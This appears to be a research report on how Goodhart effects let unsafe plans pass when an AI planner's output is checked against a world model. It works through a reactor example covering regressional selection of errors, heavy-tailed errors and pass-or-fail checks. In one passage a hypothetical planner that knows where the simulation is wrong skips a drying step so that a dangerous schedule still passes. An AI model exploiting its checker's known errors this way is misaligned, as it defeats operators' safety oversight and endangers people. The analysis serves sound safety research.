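# Regressional and adversarial Goodhart effects when an AI's plans are checked against a world model

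## How a plan is checked against a world model, and four ways the check can fail

In AI safety research, a world model is a description, usually a computer program, that predicts what will happen if an AI system takes a given action. Some researchers propose letting an AI suggest any plan, but having its operators carry the plan out only if a separate world model predicts an acceptable outcome. The appeal is that the operators don't have to understand or trust the AI that wrote the plan. They do have to trust the world model, and models of real systems contain errors. Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics, says that a measure that tracks a goal well in ordinary conditions often stops tracking it once someone optimizes for the measure. This is a reason to worry about the model's errors, because an AI that searches for plans that pass the check is optimizing for the check.

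### From proposal to approval

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed version of the idea, with three parts besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world. The safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that outsiders can audit, that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the model. Here, "the planner" means whatever proposes the plans, from a simple search procedure to a very capable AI, and "the checking model" means the world model that predicts what those plans would do.

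Suppose an AI plans each day's operation of a reactor at a chemical plant. The reaction gives off heat, and the safety specification requires the pressure in the vessel to stay below 10 bar. The planner writes a schedule of feed rates, temperatures and coolant valve settings for the next 24 hours. The checking model, a simulation of the plant, uses the schedule and the plant's current state to predict the temperature and pressure through the day. The verifier compares the prediction with the specification. A plan with a predicted peak of 9.4 bar passes, and the control system carries it out. If the predicted peak is 10.3 bar, the plan fails and the planner has to propose another.

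Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal definition. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the sensors will show. A specification φ assigns a number φ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and a model *m*. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if it falls in a permitted range. For the reactor, the number could be the probability that the pressure stays below 10 bar all day, and the permitted range could be 0.9999 to 1. A fixed schedule is a very simple policy, so the definition covers it.

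The real plant does not appear in φ(π, *m*). A correct proof that the pressure stays below 10 bar holds for the simulation, and it applies to the reactor only as far as the simulation predicts the reactor correctly. However, a certificate that covers a set of possible models can remain valid despite some errors in any one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the certificate holds "relative to the world model", and their definition requires the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. They also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup controller ready to take over. To the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, they reply in part that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

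Current systems have the same limit. In *SafeInferCom* (2026), a paper on robot task planning, an external formal verifier classifies a plan as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. The guarantee holds only relative to the task description the verifier receives. It does not cover omissions in the symbolic model or failures of perception and physical execution.

### Where a false pass comes from

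A false pass occurs when the check accepts an unsafe plan. The cause can be in the checking model, the specification or the proof, and each needs a different remedy.

Suppose traces of water in the reactor's feed set off a side reaction that the simulation leaves out. The simulation predicts a peak of 9.4 bar for a plan with damp feed, but the real vessel reaches 11 bar. The specification was right and the verifier compared the numbers correctly, so the fault is in the checking model.

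A different plan might hold the pressure at 8 bar by venting toxic gas over the neighboring town. The simulation predicts the release accurately, but the plan passes the check because the engineers wrote a specification that limits pressure and forgot about gas. Or the simulation might correctly predict a twenty-second spike to 11 bar, but the verifier misses it because it samples the predicted pressure only once a minute. This fault is in the proof, or in the testing used in its place, and careful engineering can reduce it considerably. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read and check). They note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof.

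Work on learned world models similarly separates prediction from evaluation. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, treats them as separate stages so that an analyst can distinguish an incorrect prediction from an unsafe choice among predicted futures. In its hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle it can no longer see. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may select it. The error is then in the prediction, because the planner chose properly given what the model predicted.

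The rest of this report assumes that the specification and the proof are correct and considers only errors in the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not narrow the problem this way. Dalrymple and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to the specification. A measurable stand-in for "harm" may stop tracking actual harm once an AI optimizes for it, so the specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for an AI that plans well. The same reasoning applies to the model, because a planner that optimizes for a predicted outcome benefits both from what the model gets right and from any mistake that makes a plan look good.

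The number of such mistakes depends on how people build the model. Dalrymple and colleagues place world models on a spectrum from trained black-box simulators, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law. Hand-built models exist for aircraft controllers and similar well-understood settings. Systems that deal with people or whole economies will probably need learned models, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many learning methods are prone to being "confidently incorrect in novel situations". A plant simulation could easily combine textbook equations for heat and flow with reaction rates that engineers have fitted to last year's data.

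### Goodhart's law and the four effects

Goodhart's law goes back to a conference on monetary economics in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) identifies a conference paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart as the first reference to the law. The paper was about the new approach to monetary management that the British authorities had adopted in 1971, an experience Goodhart (1984) calls "troublesome and at times unhappy". As Goodhart (2006) restates the law, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

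The regularities Goodhart had in mind linked the quantity of money to incomes, and so to inflation. In his account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that central banks tended to target whichever measure of money had shown the most stable relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. He describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

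None of these wordings explains why the regularity collapses. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguishes at least four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them further. The later paper defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The proxy is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. When we use a checking model to judge plans, the goal is that a plan be safe in the real plant, and the proxy is the model's score for the plan, such as the predicted peak pressure, or its pass-or-fail verdict.

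In a *regressional* effect, choosing by the proxy also selects for the proxy's error. If the simulation's pressure predictions are slightly too high for some plans and slightly too low for others, the plan with the lowest predicted pressure is probably one whose prediction is too low.

An *extremal* effect occurs when the best-scoring plans involve conditions where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, engineers may have tested the simulation between 150 and 200 °C, while the best-scoring plan runs the reactor at 260 °C, where a different reaction takes over.

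A *causal* effect occurs when a plan acts on something that was correlated with the goal but didn't cause it. In the plant's logs, a closed coolant valve coincides with low pressure because operators open the valve when the pressure rises. A simulation that has learned this correlation predicts low pressure for a plan that keeps the valve shut, but the real reactor overheats when the plan is carried out.

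An *adversarial* effect requires an agent that has a different goal and exploits the proxy to serve it. A planner that pursues output above everything else, and has learned that the simulation omits the side reaction with water, could skip the step that dries the feed. Skipping it saves four hours and raises output, and the plan still passes the check.

Goodhart's original setting had many agents who could respond to a policy, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* counts the adversarial effect as the main mechanism behind the original law. Goodhart's recent work fits that reading. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyzes predictive models that developers train on clean data and then apply to people who alter their inputs, at some known cost, to get a better prediction. A bank's customers or a loan applicant can learn the rules and change their behavior, but a list of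 candidate plans for a reactor cannot. Applying the law to plan-checking therefore shouldn't assume an opponent. There is still danger without one, because the regressional, extremal and causal effects don't require an opponent.

Optimizing a proxy does not always do damage, either. *On the strength of Goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) points to formal work that tries to distinguish when it helps the intended goal and when it does harm.

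### Search strength and knowledge of the errors

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. A simple measure of that power for a planner is its search strength, the number of candidate plans it compares before it submits one. A planner that compares ten million schedules for the reactor searches much harder than one that compares ten. Many practical planners do more than draw plans at random. The cross-entropy method, a common choice with learned world models, draws a batch of candidate plans, keeps those with the best predicted results and draws the next batch near them. The number of candidates is a cruder measure for a method like that, but it is still a reasonable default.

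Search is blind if it uses the check's scores or verdicts but has no information about where they are wrong. A false pass gets the same verdict as a safe plan, so a blind search can neither aim for false passes nor avoid them. It can still end up with them, because it keeps the plans with good scores, and an error in the plan's favor is one way to get a good score. *SAFER* (2026), on planning for self-driving cars, figuratively describes the optimizer as "drawn to the errors of the model" in regions where the model had no training. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that with a standard planner, planning longer makes a learned model more confident and the plan worse.

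The planner that skips the drying step, by contrast, represents the checker's errors, meaning that it has information about where the checking model's predictions differ from reality and can use it to choose plans. This information can be incomplete, since the information that the simulation ignores water is enough to exploit that one gap.

The four effects can therefore differ in whether they grow as the planner searches harder and whether they need a planner that represents the checker's errors. Any combination is possible. An effect might grow with search without requiring any knowledge of the errors, or it might require that knowledge but depend very little on the amount of search. A planner could also have both the knowledge and a great deal of computing power.

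The answers matter because a blind planner and an informed planner can submit the same dangerous plan, and examining the plan will not always reveal which kind of planner produced it. A blind planner might find the schedule without the drying step after 200,000 candidates and submit it because its predicted output is high and it passes the check. An informed planner might write the same schedule at the first attempt, and the reactor would burst in either case.

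The operators can limit the blind planner's search. A cap of one hundred candidates would probably have stopped it before it reached that schedule, though it would also have missed some good schedules. Operators can also accept a plan that scores well without insisting on the best score. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends roughly this against extremal effects. It suggests choosing a high value of the proxy, but not one so high that it leads into a domain drastically different from the one where people learned the proxy.

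Limiting the number of candidate plans would do almost nothing against the informed planner, which needs only one. The result in that case depends on the planner's knowledge and its aim. A planner that knew the simulation equally well but aimed to run the plant safely could keep the drying step and tell the engineers about the gap. There are few remedies for a planner with a different aim. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the proxy secret from the adversary. For the reactor, that would mean keeping the simulation's code and the record of its past mistakes out of the planner's reach. Even this is unlikely to work against a superintelligent adversary, according to the paper.

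## Regressional effects: choosing the best-scoring plan also selects for the model's error

If the simulation's errors follow no pattern, they cancel out over many plans, so engineers who test it on a random sample will find it accurate on average. But the planner submits the plan with the best score. Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise them, so the simulation tends to overestimate the plan that gets submitted.

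### Why the best score is too high

A simple model treats a plan's score as the sum of two parts:

score = true value + error

For the reactor, the true value could be the gap between the 10-bar limit and the pressure the vessel would really reach, and the score would be the gap the simulation predicts. Manheim and Garrabrant use this model with an error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The calculation is easy if we also assume that the error averages zero and is independent of the true value. Independence means that knowing how safe a plan really is wouldn't help an engineer predict how far off the simulation will be.

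Suppose the true value and the error both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the two have the same distribution, a plan that scores *s* has a true value of *s*/2 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, so the best of 100 plans scores about 3.5 on average and has a true value of about 1.8. The best of 10,000 plans scores about 5.4 and has a true value of about 2.7. For a million plans, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4.

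The chosen plan gets better with more search, but the amount by which its score overrates it also grows, from 1.8 to 3.4. This gap grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans, so ten thousand times as much search does not quite double it. A more accurate simulation makes the gap smaller. In general, if true values have variance τ² and errors have variance σ², a fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of a high score is error, on average. If the standard deviation of the errors is a third that of the true values, this fraction is 10 percent.

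The search in this calculation is blind, but it still selects a plan whose error would be very unusual in a random sample. Only about one plan in 3,000 has an error of 3.4 or more. *Optimization Amplifies*, an essay on why AI safety needs mathematical precision, describes this as a general property of optimization, in which choosing the most extreme of many options makes very unlikely outcomes much more likely. Engineers could test the simulation on a hundred random plans, find no error above 3, and then routinely get errors that large from a planner that compares a million.

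### Is the effect benign?

*Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the regressional effect "by far the most benign" of the four, though also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all. It calls the effect benign because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice in expectation. This holds in the normal model, where the expected true value *s*/2 rises with the score *s*, so someone who only wants the best available plan can ignore the effect.

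A safety check, by contrast, has to establish a level, such as a peak pressure below 10 bar, and the model's error distorts the estimate of that level. Suppose the real peaks of the planner's candidate schedules average 10.4 bar, with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, and the simulation's errors also have a standard deviation of 0.2 bar. The planner submits the schedule with the lowest predicted peak. An engineer then calculates the chance that the real peak exceeds 10 bar, knowing how large the errors usually are but forgetting that the planner selected this schedule from many.

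| Plans compared | Predicted peak of the best plan | Average real peak | Engineer's estimate of the chance of exceeding 10 bar | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.69 bar | 10.05 bar | 6% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 9.31 bar | 9.86 bar | 1 in 3,500 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.02 bar | 9.71 bar | 1 in 2 million | 2% |

More search makes the submitted plan safer, just as *Goodhart Taxonomy* implies. But the engineer's estimate improves far faster than the plan does. It is too low by a factor of ten after 100 plans and by a factor of about 40,000 after a million. If the safety specification demands a probability of at least 0.9999 that the pressure stays below the limit, the million-plan schedule appears to qualify easily, although its real probability is about 0.98. (A planner that submits any plan that passes, instead of the best one, raises a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

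The ranking is only safe if the simulation is about equally reliable for every plan. Suppose again that true values have a standard deviation of 1, but that errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for routine schedules and 2 for unusual ones. A routine schedule that scores 3 is worth 2.4 on average, while an unusual schedule that scores 6 is worth only 1.2. The planner would submit the unusual one because it scores higher. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* points to a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which essentially shows that the top scorer can be predictably the wrong choice when reliability varies enough between options. So "benign" fits a simulation with uniform errors when people use it to choose between plans, but fits poorly when they use it to certify them.

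### The optimizer's curse and its correction

Decision analysts met the same problem when comparing the estimated values of different projects. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name "optimizer's curse" to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The post's author published a paper with much the same content a year later and recalls that it "disappeared without a trace".

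*Optimizer's curse*, a reference entry, quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three alternatives all have a true value of zero and an analyst estimates each with a standard normal error. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that alternative should expect its true value to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With 30 alternatives, the expected shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Because the alternatives are equally good, picking the highest estimate gains nothing, and the entire excess is error.

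The expected disappointment shrinks as the alternatives' true values get further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper, and the analyst picks the best alternative 73 percent of the time. At a separation of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07. The curse is therefore worst when options are close together relative to the error, as they are when a planner refines a schedule through thousands of small changes.

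Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust every estimate with Bayesian methods before comparing them. In the normal case, the adjustment moves each score toward the average of all candidates:

corrected score = average + *k* × (score − average), where *k* = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

In the reactor example, the average is 10.4 bar and *k* is one half, so a predicted peak of 9.31 bar becomes 9.86 bar, the peak the plant would reach on average. The formula does not include the number of plans, so an operator can apply it without knowing whether the planner compared a hundred schedules or a million, and the expected disappointment is zero in both cases. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged unless reliability varies between plans, in which case less reliable predictions get a smaller *k*, which also corrects the ranking. The routine schedule above then has a corrected score of 2.4 and the unusual one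 1.2, so the planner would now submit the routine one.

The correction depends on three numbers: the average true value of the planner's candidates, the spread of those true values, and the size of the simulation's errors. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the bias remains if the assumed prior (here, the average and spread of the true values) differs from the real one. A hierarchical model partly addresses this by estimating the prior from the data. But the simulated scores only reveal the total variance, τ² + σ², not how much of it comes from real differences between plans and how much from error. Suppose the engineers believe the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, but it is really 0.2. They will attribute seven-eighths of the variance to real differences, and the corrected peak will be 9.45 bar instead of 9.86. They could discover the mistake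 by running some of the plans in a real or pilot plant and measuring the pressure, but not by simulating more plans, even another million.

The prior is also specific to one planner. If the operators install a new planner that proposes better or worse schedules, the average and the spread change, and the old correction no longer applies.

### A second model with independent errors

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests another repair, which requires much less knowledge because it needs no prior. The planner uses one proxy to choose a plan, and the operators estimate that plan's value with a second proxy, whose error is independent of the first's. Machine-learning researchers do this when they set aside part of their data for testing. For the reactor, the planner could pick the schedule with the lowest peak in one simulation, and the operators could then run only that schedule through another. The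 selection favored errors in the first simulation only, so the second gives an estimate that is right on average.

This works only if the second model plays no part in the choice. If the planner sees the second model's result and tries again whenever it is bad, the planner is searching against both models. Suppose the planner averages the two scores, and true values and errors are all standard normal. The best-scoring of 10,000 plans then has a true value of about 3.1, compared with 2.7 when the planner uses one model, because the averaged score is more accurate. However, the averaged score still overrates the plan by about 1.6, and no independent model is left to detect the error. Operators with two models therefore have to choose between using the second to find a better plan and reserving it for an unbiased estimate of the chosen plan's value.

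Independence is also hard to get. Two teams may build their simulations from the same textbook equations and last year's plant data, and both may leave out the side reaction with water. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second model removes only half of the overrating and would still rate the best-scoring of 10,000 plans about 1.4 too high. For this reason, a measurement on physical equipment is more valuable than a second simulation, although it costs more and may not be possible for a dangerous plan.

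### Heavy tails: when more search stops helping

In every calculation so far in which plans really differ and the errors are equally large for all of them, more search has produced a better plan. This result depends on the shape of the error distribution's tail, the part far from its average. In a normal distribution, values quickly become very rare as they get further from the mean. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example that a normal value at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1 percent chance of being at least five above. A very high score is therefore much more likely to come from a fairly good plan with a fairly large error than from an average plan with an enormous error.

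A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls slowly as they get larger. A simulation's errors could be distributed like this if it is accurate to a tenth of a bar for nearly all schedules but wrong by several bar for the few that trigger a reaction it omits. An enormous error can then be more likely than a moderately large error combined with a moderately large true value, in which case the best scores are almost entirely error.

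El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the score and the true value relate within the top-scoring fraction of plans as that fraction shrinks. They do this for several pairs of distributions of the true value and the error. They call the effect weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. The table gives their main results, with the true value and the error independent in every row.

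| True value | Error | What happens as search gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation among top plans fades very slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The true value rises, then stays constant (weak) |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The true value rises, then falls back to that of a random plan (strong) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide |
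| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Score and true value become negatively correlated (strong) |

In the normal case (the first row), the chosen plan keeps improving even as the correlation approaches zero. The correlation fades because the top plans all have nearly the same score, so the score no longer distinguishes them. When the error is as large as the spread of true values, the correlation is about a quarter within the top ten-thousandth of plans and about a fifth within the top millionth. When the error is a tenth as large, the correlation is lost at about one plan in 5 × 10²¹ by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, which is well beyond any realistic search.

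With exponential errors, searching for higher-scoring plans stops improving their true value once scores pass 1. No plan's true value exceeds 1, so any higher score must include a positive error. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that however large an error already is, the expected amount beyond that is the same. Raising the required score from 2 to 3 therefore makes good and bad plans less likely to qualify by the same factor, so the mix of selected plans doesn't change. If the error averages 0.1, the average true value of the selected plans levels off at about 0.90.

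Power-law errors are worse because the expected excess grows with the size of the error. A bad plan needs a larger error than a good plan to reach the same high score, and once it has such an error, it tends to overshoot by more. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to bad plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between score and true value over all plans is 0.9, choosing from less than the top 49 percent may do harm. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent. Choosing the top 1 percent, comparable to taking the best of 100 plans, requires a correlation of 0.99995. When the true values also follow a power law, it can take much stricter selection to cause harm. In one of their plots, harm appears only when selecting about one plan in four million.

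El-Mhamdi and Hoang have only numerical results for log-normally distributed errors, and they caution that the computation may be unreliable. The results show the true value rising, falling and rising again.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reaches a similar conclusion in more general terms, again under independence. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then in the limit of strong selection the chosen plan is worth no more than a random one. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, the true value of the chosen plan keeps rising as selection gets stronger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extend the result to language models trained on a learned reward with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the reward's errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily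 good. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an extremely high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

### When the error depends on the plan

If the true value and the error are independent, selecting by score never gives a plan that is worse, on average, than one picked at random, even in the heavy-tailed cases. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* states this result and leaves the proof as an exercise, but it also explains why independence probably fails when people evaluate plans. Complicated plans tend to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate, so large effects and large errors occur together. Some dependence might help, since a good plan that comes with a formal proof can be easier to check. A review published with the post goes further and calls independence implausible, because people usually worry about Goodhart's law when a proxy behaves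 differently in different domains, which is mainly a concern about extremal effects.

If the model's error is not independent of a plan's true value, the expected true value of the selected plans can fall without limit as selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example of this in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst plans. Anyone who tested only the average and variance of the errors would find nothing wrong with the model.

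Normal errors can also cause problems if their distribution depends on the plan. Suppose the true values are standard normal, and the simulation is exactly right for plans worth more than 1 or less than −1 but has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the plans in between. Among a million plans, the best has a true value and a score of about 4.9. But the highest score among the roughly 680,000 plans with errors is around 10, so the planner will almost certainly submit a plan worth less than 1. If the same errors applied to all plans, the chosen plan would be worth about 2.2. Making the simulation perfect for the best plans has therefore made the planner's choice worse.

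A 2025 paper by Majka and El-Mhamdi studies dependence more systematically. They find that when the goal and the error both have light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. They judge this by the correlation among top plans, which can be near zero whether the chosen plan keeps improving or has stopped, so their finding is compatible with the example above. For a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error, they give an example where over-optimization occurs at a rate inversely proportional to how heavy the tail is.

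*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses both sets of results to argue for a limit on optimization. General-purpose AI systems have goals, such as satisfying human preferences, that nobody can write down mathematically, so the error between proxy and goal is also unknown, including its tail. Nobody can therefore tell in advance where further optimization starts to do harm. Maier and colleagues describe the strong effect as a "plausible default", but acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions.

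The argument is weaker for the reactor than for human preferences, because engineers can measure pressure and compare it with the prediction. These comparisons tell them a lot about ordinary errors but little about the tail, since learning how often the simulation makes a one-in-a-million error takes something like a million measured runs. A planner that compares a million schedules in simulation will reach that part of the distribution in an afternoon. So engineers can't locate the breaking point when checking plans either. The claim that harm is the default does not follow as easily, because it depends on the tail being heavy, and nobody has measured whether it is.

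A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang quite closely resembles checking plans against a faulty model. An algorithm recommends content to a user, whose tastes shift toward whatever they have already seen. The model used to select the algorithm has the user's real preference right but one parameter wrong, so it underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, predicted and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best available algorithm had a true satisfaction of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that one wrong parameter can produce the dangerous kind of error even when the model's predictions have no randomness.

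The tail results apply to scores that can grow without limit, such as a predicted profit or yield. A check that outputs a probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so its errors have no heavy tail. It can still fail because many plans, including bad ones, can share the top score.

### Errors that come from too little data

Researchers do know where the errors come from in one important case. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study a planner whose model has the correct states, actions and rewards, but estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state. It makes these estimates from *n* observations of what happened next for every combination of state and action. The planner follows whichever policy is best according to this model.

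Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much value the planner loses by acting on the estimated model. The part of the limit that comes from the model's errors is proportional to

√(log(number of policies searched) / *n*)

apart from some constants inside the logarithm. The square root of a logarithm is the same slow growth as in the normal example, now for a planner that searches over whole policies. Data counteracts it: four times as many observations halve this part of the limit.

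The number of policies that could come out best depends on how far ahead the planner looks. If it considers only the immediate reward, the same policy can come out best whatever the model predicts about the future. With a long enough horizon, nearly every policy could be best for some version of the model, so errors in the estimates have many more ways to influence the choice. But a planner with a shorter horizon ignores later consequences, so the limit is lowest at an intermediate horizon.

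Their experiments on small random problems with ten states and two actions followed this pattern. Longer horizons always improved the chosen policy's value in the estimated model, but its value in the true problem rose and then fell. The best horizon was longer when there was more data. The number of policies can't fully explain the decline, because a longer horizon also lets errors accumulate over more steps, and the mathematical bound includes a separate factor for that.

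For the reactor, the result supports letting the planner choose from a smaller set of policies when operators have little data. They can enlarge the set as they collect more measurements. This rule applies only to errors that more data would remove. If the simulation has no variable for water in the feed, more measurements will make its predictions more accurate for the average feed, but the predictions will still be wrong whenever the feed is damp.

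## Pass-or-fail checks: when trying more plans makes a false pass more likely

A safety check usually accepts or rejects a plan without ranking it. A check that limits a reactor schedule to 10 bar, for example, treats predicted peak pressures of 9.0 and 9.9 bar the same. The planner needs some other way to choose among the passing plans, and that method determines whether more search produces more false passes.

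### Taking the first passing plan or the most useful one

Suppose one candidate plan in 100 is unsafe, and the check passes every safe plan and one in 1,000 unsafe plans. Out of 10 million candidates, all 9.9 million safe plans pass, and so do 100 of the 100,000 unsafe ones. About one in 99,000 passing plans is therefore unsafe.

A planner that draws candidates at random and carries out the first one that passes will run an unsafe plan about once in 99,000 times. The number of candidates it had to try doesn't change this rate, because a rejected plan doesn't affect the next draw.

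A second planner checks *N* candidates and carries out the passing plan with the highest output. Suppose every unsafe plan produces more than every safe one, perhaps because the unsafe plans skip slow precautions. A single false pass among the *N* candidates is then enough for the planner to end up with an unsafe plan. Each candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a false pass, so the probability is

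1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*N*

This is about 1 percent for 1,000 candidates, 63 percent for 100,000 and over 99.9 percent for a million. The check is the same as before, and neither planner knows anything about its errors. A later section covers planners that know which unsafe plans pass. If a plan's output is unrelated to its danger, the most productive passing plan is no more likely to be unsafe than any other passing plan, and the rate stays at one in 99,000 however large *N* is.

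Most real cases probably lie between these two. The table gives the chance that the planner ends up with an unsafe plan. Except in the last row, it assumes that output is normally distributed with the same spread for safe and unsafe plans.

| Output of unsafe plans | 1,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as safe plans | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| One standard deviation higher on average | 0.017% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
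| Three standard deviations higher on average | 0.4% | 9% | 30% |
| Higher than every safe plan | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

With an advantage of one standard deviation, trying a thousand times as many plans raises the risk only about fivefold. Engineers can estimate this advantage without knowing where the model is wrong, if they assume that false passes are about as productive as other unsafe plans. The check in this example rejects only unsafe plans, so engineers can compare the output of rejected plans with that of passing plans.

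Even a tiny advantage can decide the outcome if output has a hard upper limit. *Optimization Amplifies* gives an example with random numbers between 0 and 1. Among ten such numbers, picking the one furthest from 0.499 gives much the same result as picking the one furthest from 0.501. With a huge set of numbers, the first rule almost certainly picks one near 1 and the second picks one near 0. Similarly, if the best unsafe schedule yields slightly more than the best safe one, the difference will rarely affect a light search, but a search heavy enough to find both will select the unsafe one.

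As with rare large errors, ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem in advance. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves that the number of random samples needed to detect violations is on the order of one divided by the violation rate, which here means about 100,000 test runs.

### Where the threshold comes in

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who sets a threshold *c* on the proxy and permits every state that scores at least *c*. Operators with a pass-or-fail check are in much the same position. In this model, which does not include the number of candidates, the selection comes from the threshold. A higher *c* selects more strongly for the proxy and therefore for its error.

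The real peaks of the reactor schedules in the previous section averaged 10.4 bar. If the check passes any schedule with a predicted peak below 10 bar, about one in 13 passes, and 82 percent of those would exceed 10 bar. Choosing the schedule with the lowest predicted peak cut that risk to 2 percent after a million plans, but searching more doesn't reduce the risk for a planner that takes the first schedule that passes.

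Operators can recover part of the benefit by adding a safety margin. If the check requires a predicted peak below 9.5 bar, the share of passing schedules that actually exceed 10 bar falls to 27 percent. Only about one schedule in 1,400 passes, so the planner has to try many more, but the share stays at 27 percent whether it finds a passing schedule on the tenth attempt or the ten-thousandth.

A planner that picks the most productive of the permitted plans adds a second round of selection after the regulator's threshold. If hotter schedules yield more but also raise the pressure, the most productive passing schedules will tend to have predicted peak pressures just under the limit, where even a small underestimate can cause a false pass.

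### Revising rejected plans

Many planners revise a rejected plan instead of drawing a new one at random. The verdicts then influence which plans the planner tries next, so the share of unsafe candidates is no longer fixed at one in 100.

Suppose a planner starts with an unsafe schedule and keeps making small random changes until a version passes. If one version in 100 is safe and the check still misses one unsafe plan in 1,000, about 9 percent of the plans that pass will be unsafe. If only one version in 1,000 is safe, half of the plans that pass will be unsafe. The check is as accurate as before, but nearly all the plans the planner tries are now unsafe, so the check has many more chances to pass an unsafe one.

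Accepted plans can steer the search too. In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection, where each generation of candidates comes from the states selected in the previous one. False passes are likely to cluster. For example, a simulation that ignores water in the feed will wrongly accept many similar schedules with damp feed, so once the planner finds one, small variations on it will often be false passes as well. If these schedules are also more productive than safe ones, a planner that keeps the most productive accepted schedules can fill a generation with false passes. The search is still blind, because the verdicts don't show which acceptances are mistakes.

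Researchers have observed some of these problems when language models revise their work. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) studied models that edit code for drawing figures and revise it after feedback from an automated checker. Revision helped even when the checker was unreliable, as long as the checker seldom accepted a figure too early and gave feedback specific enough to act on. False passes were especially harmful because they ended the revision while the figure was still wrong.

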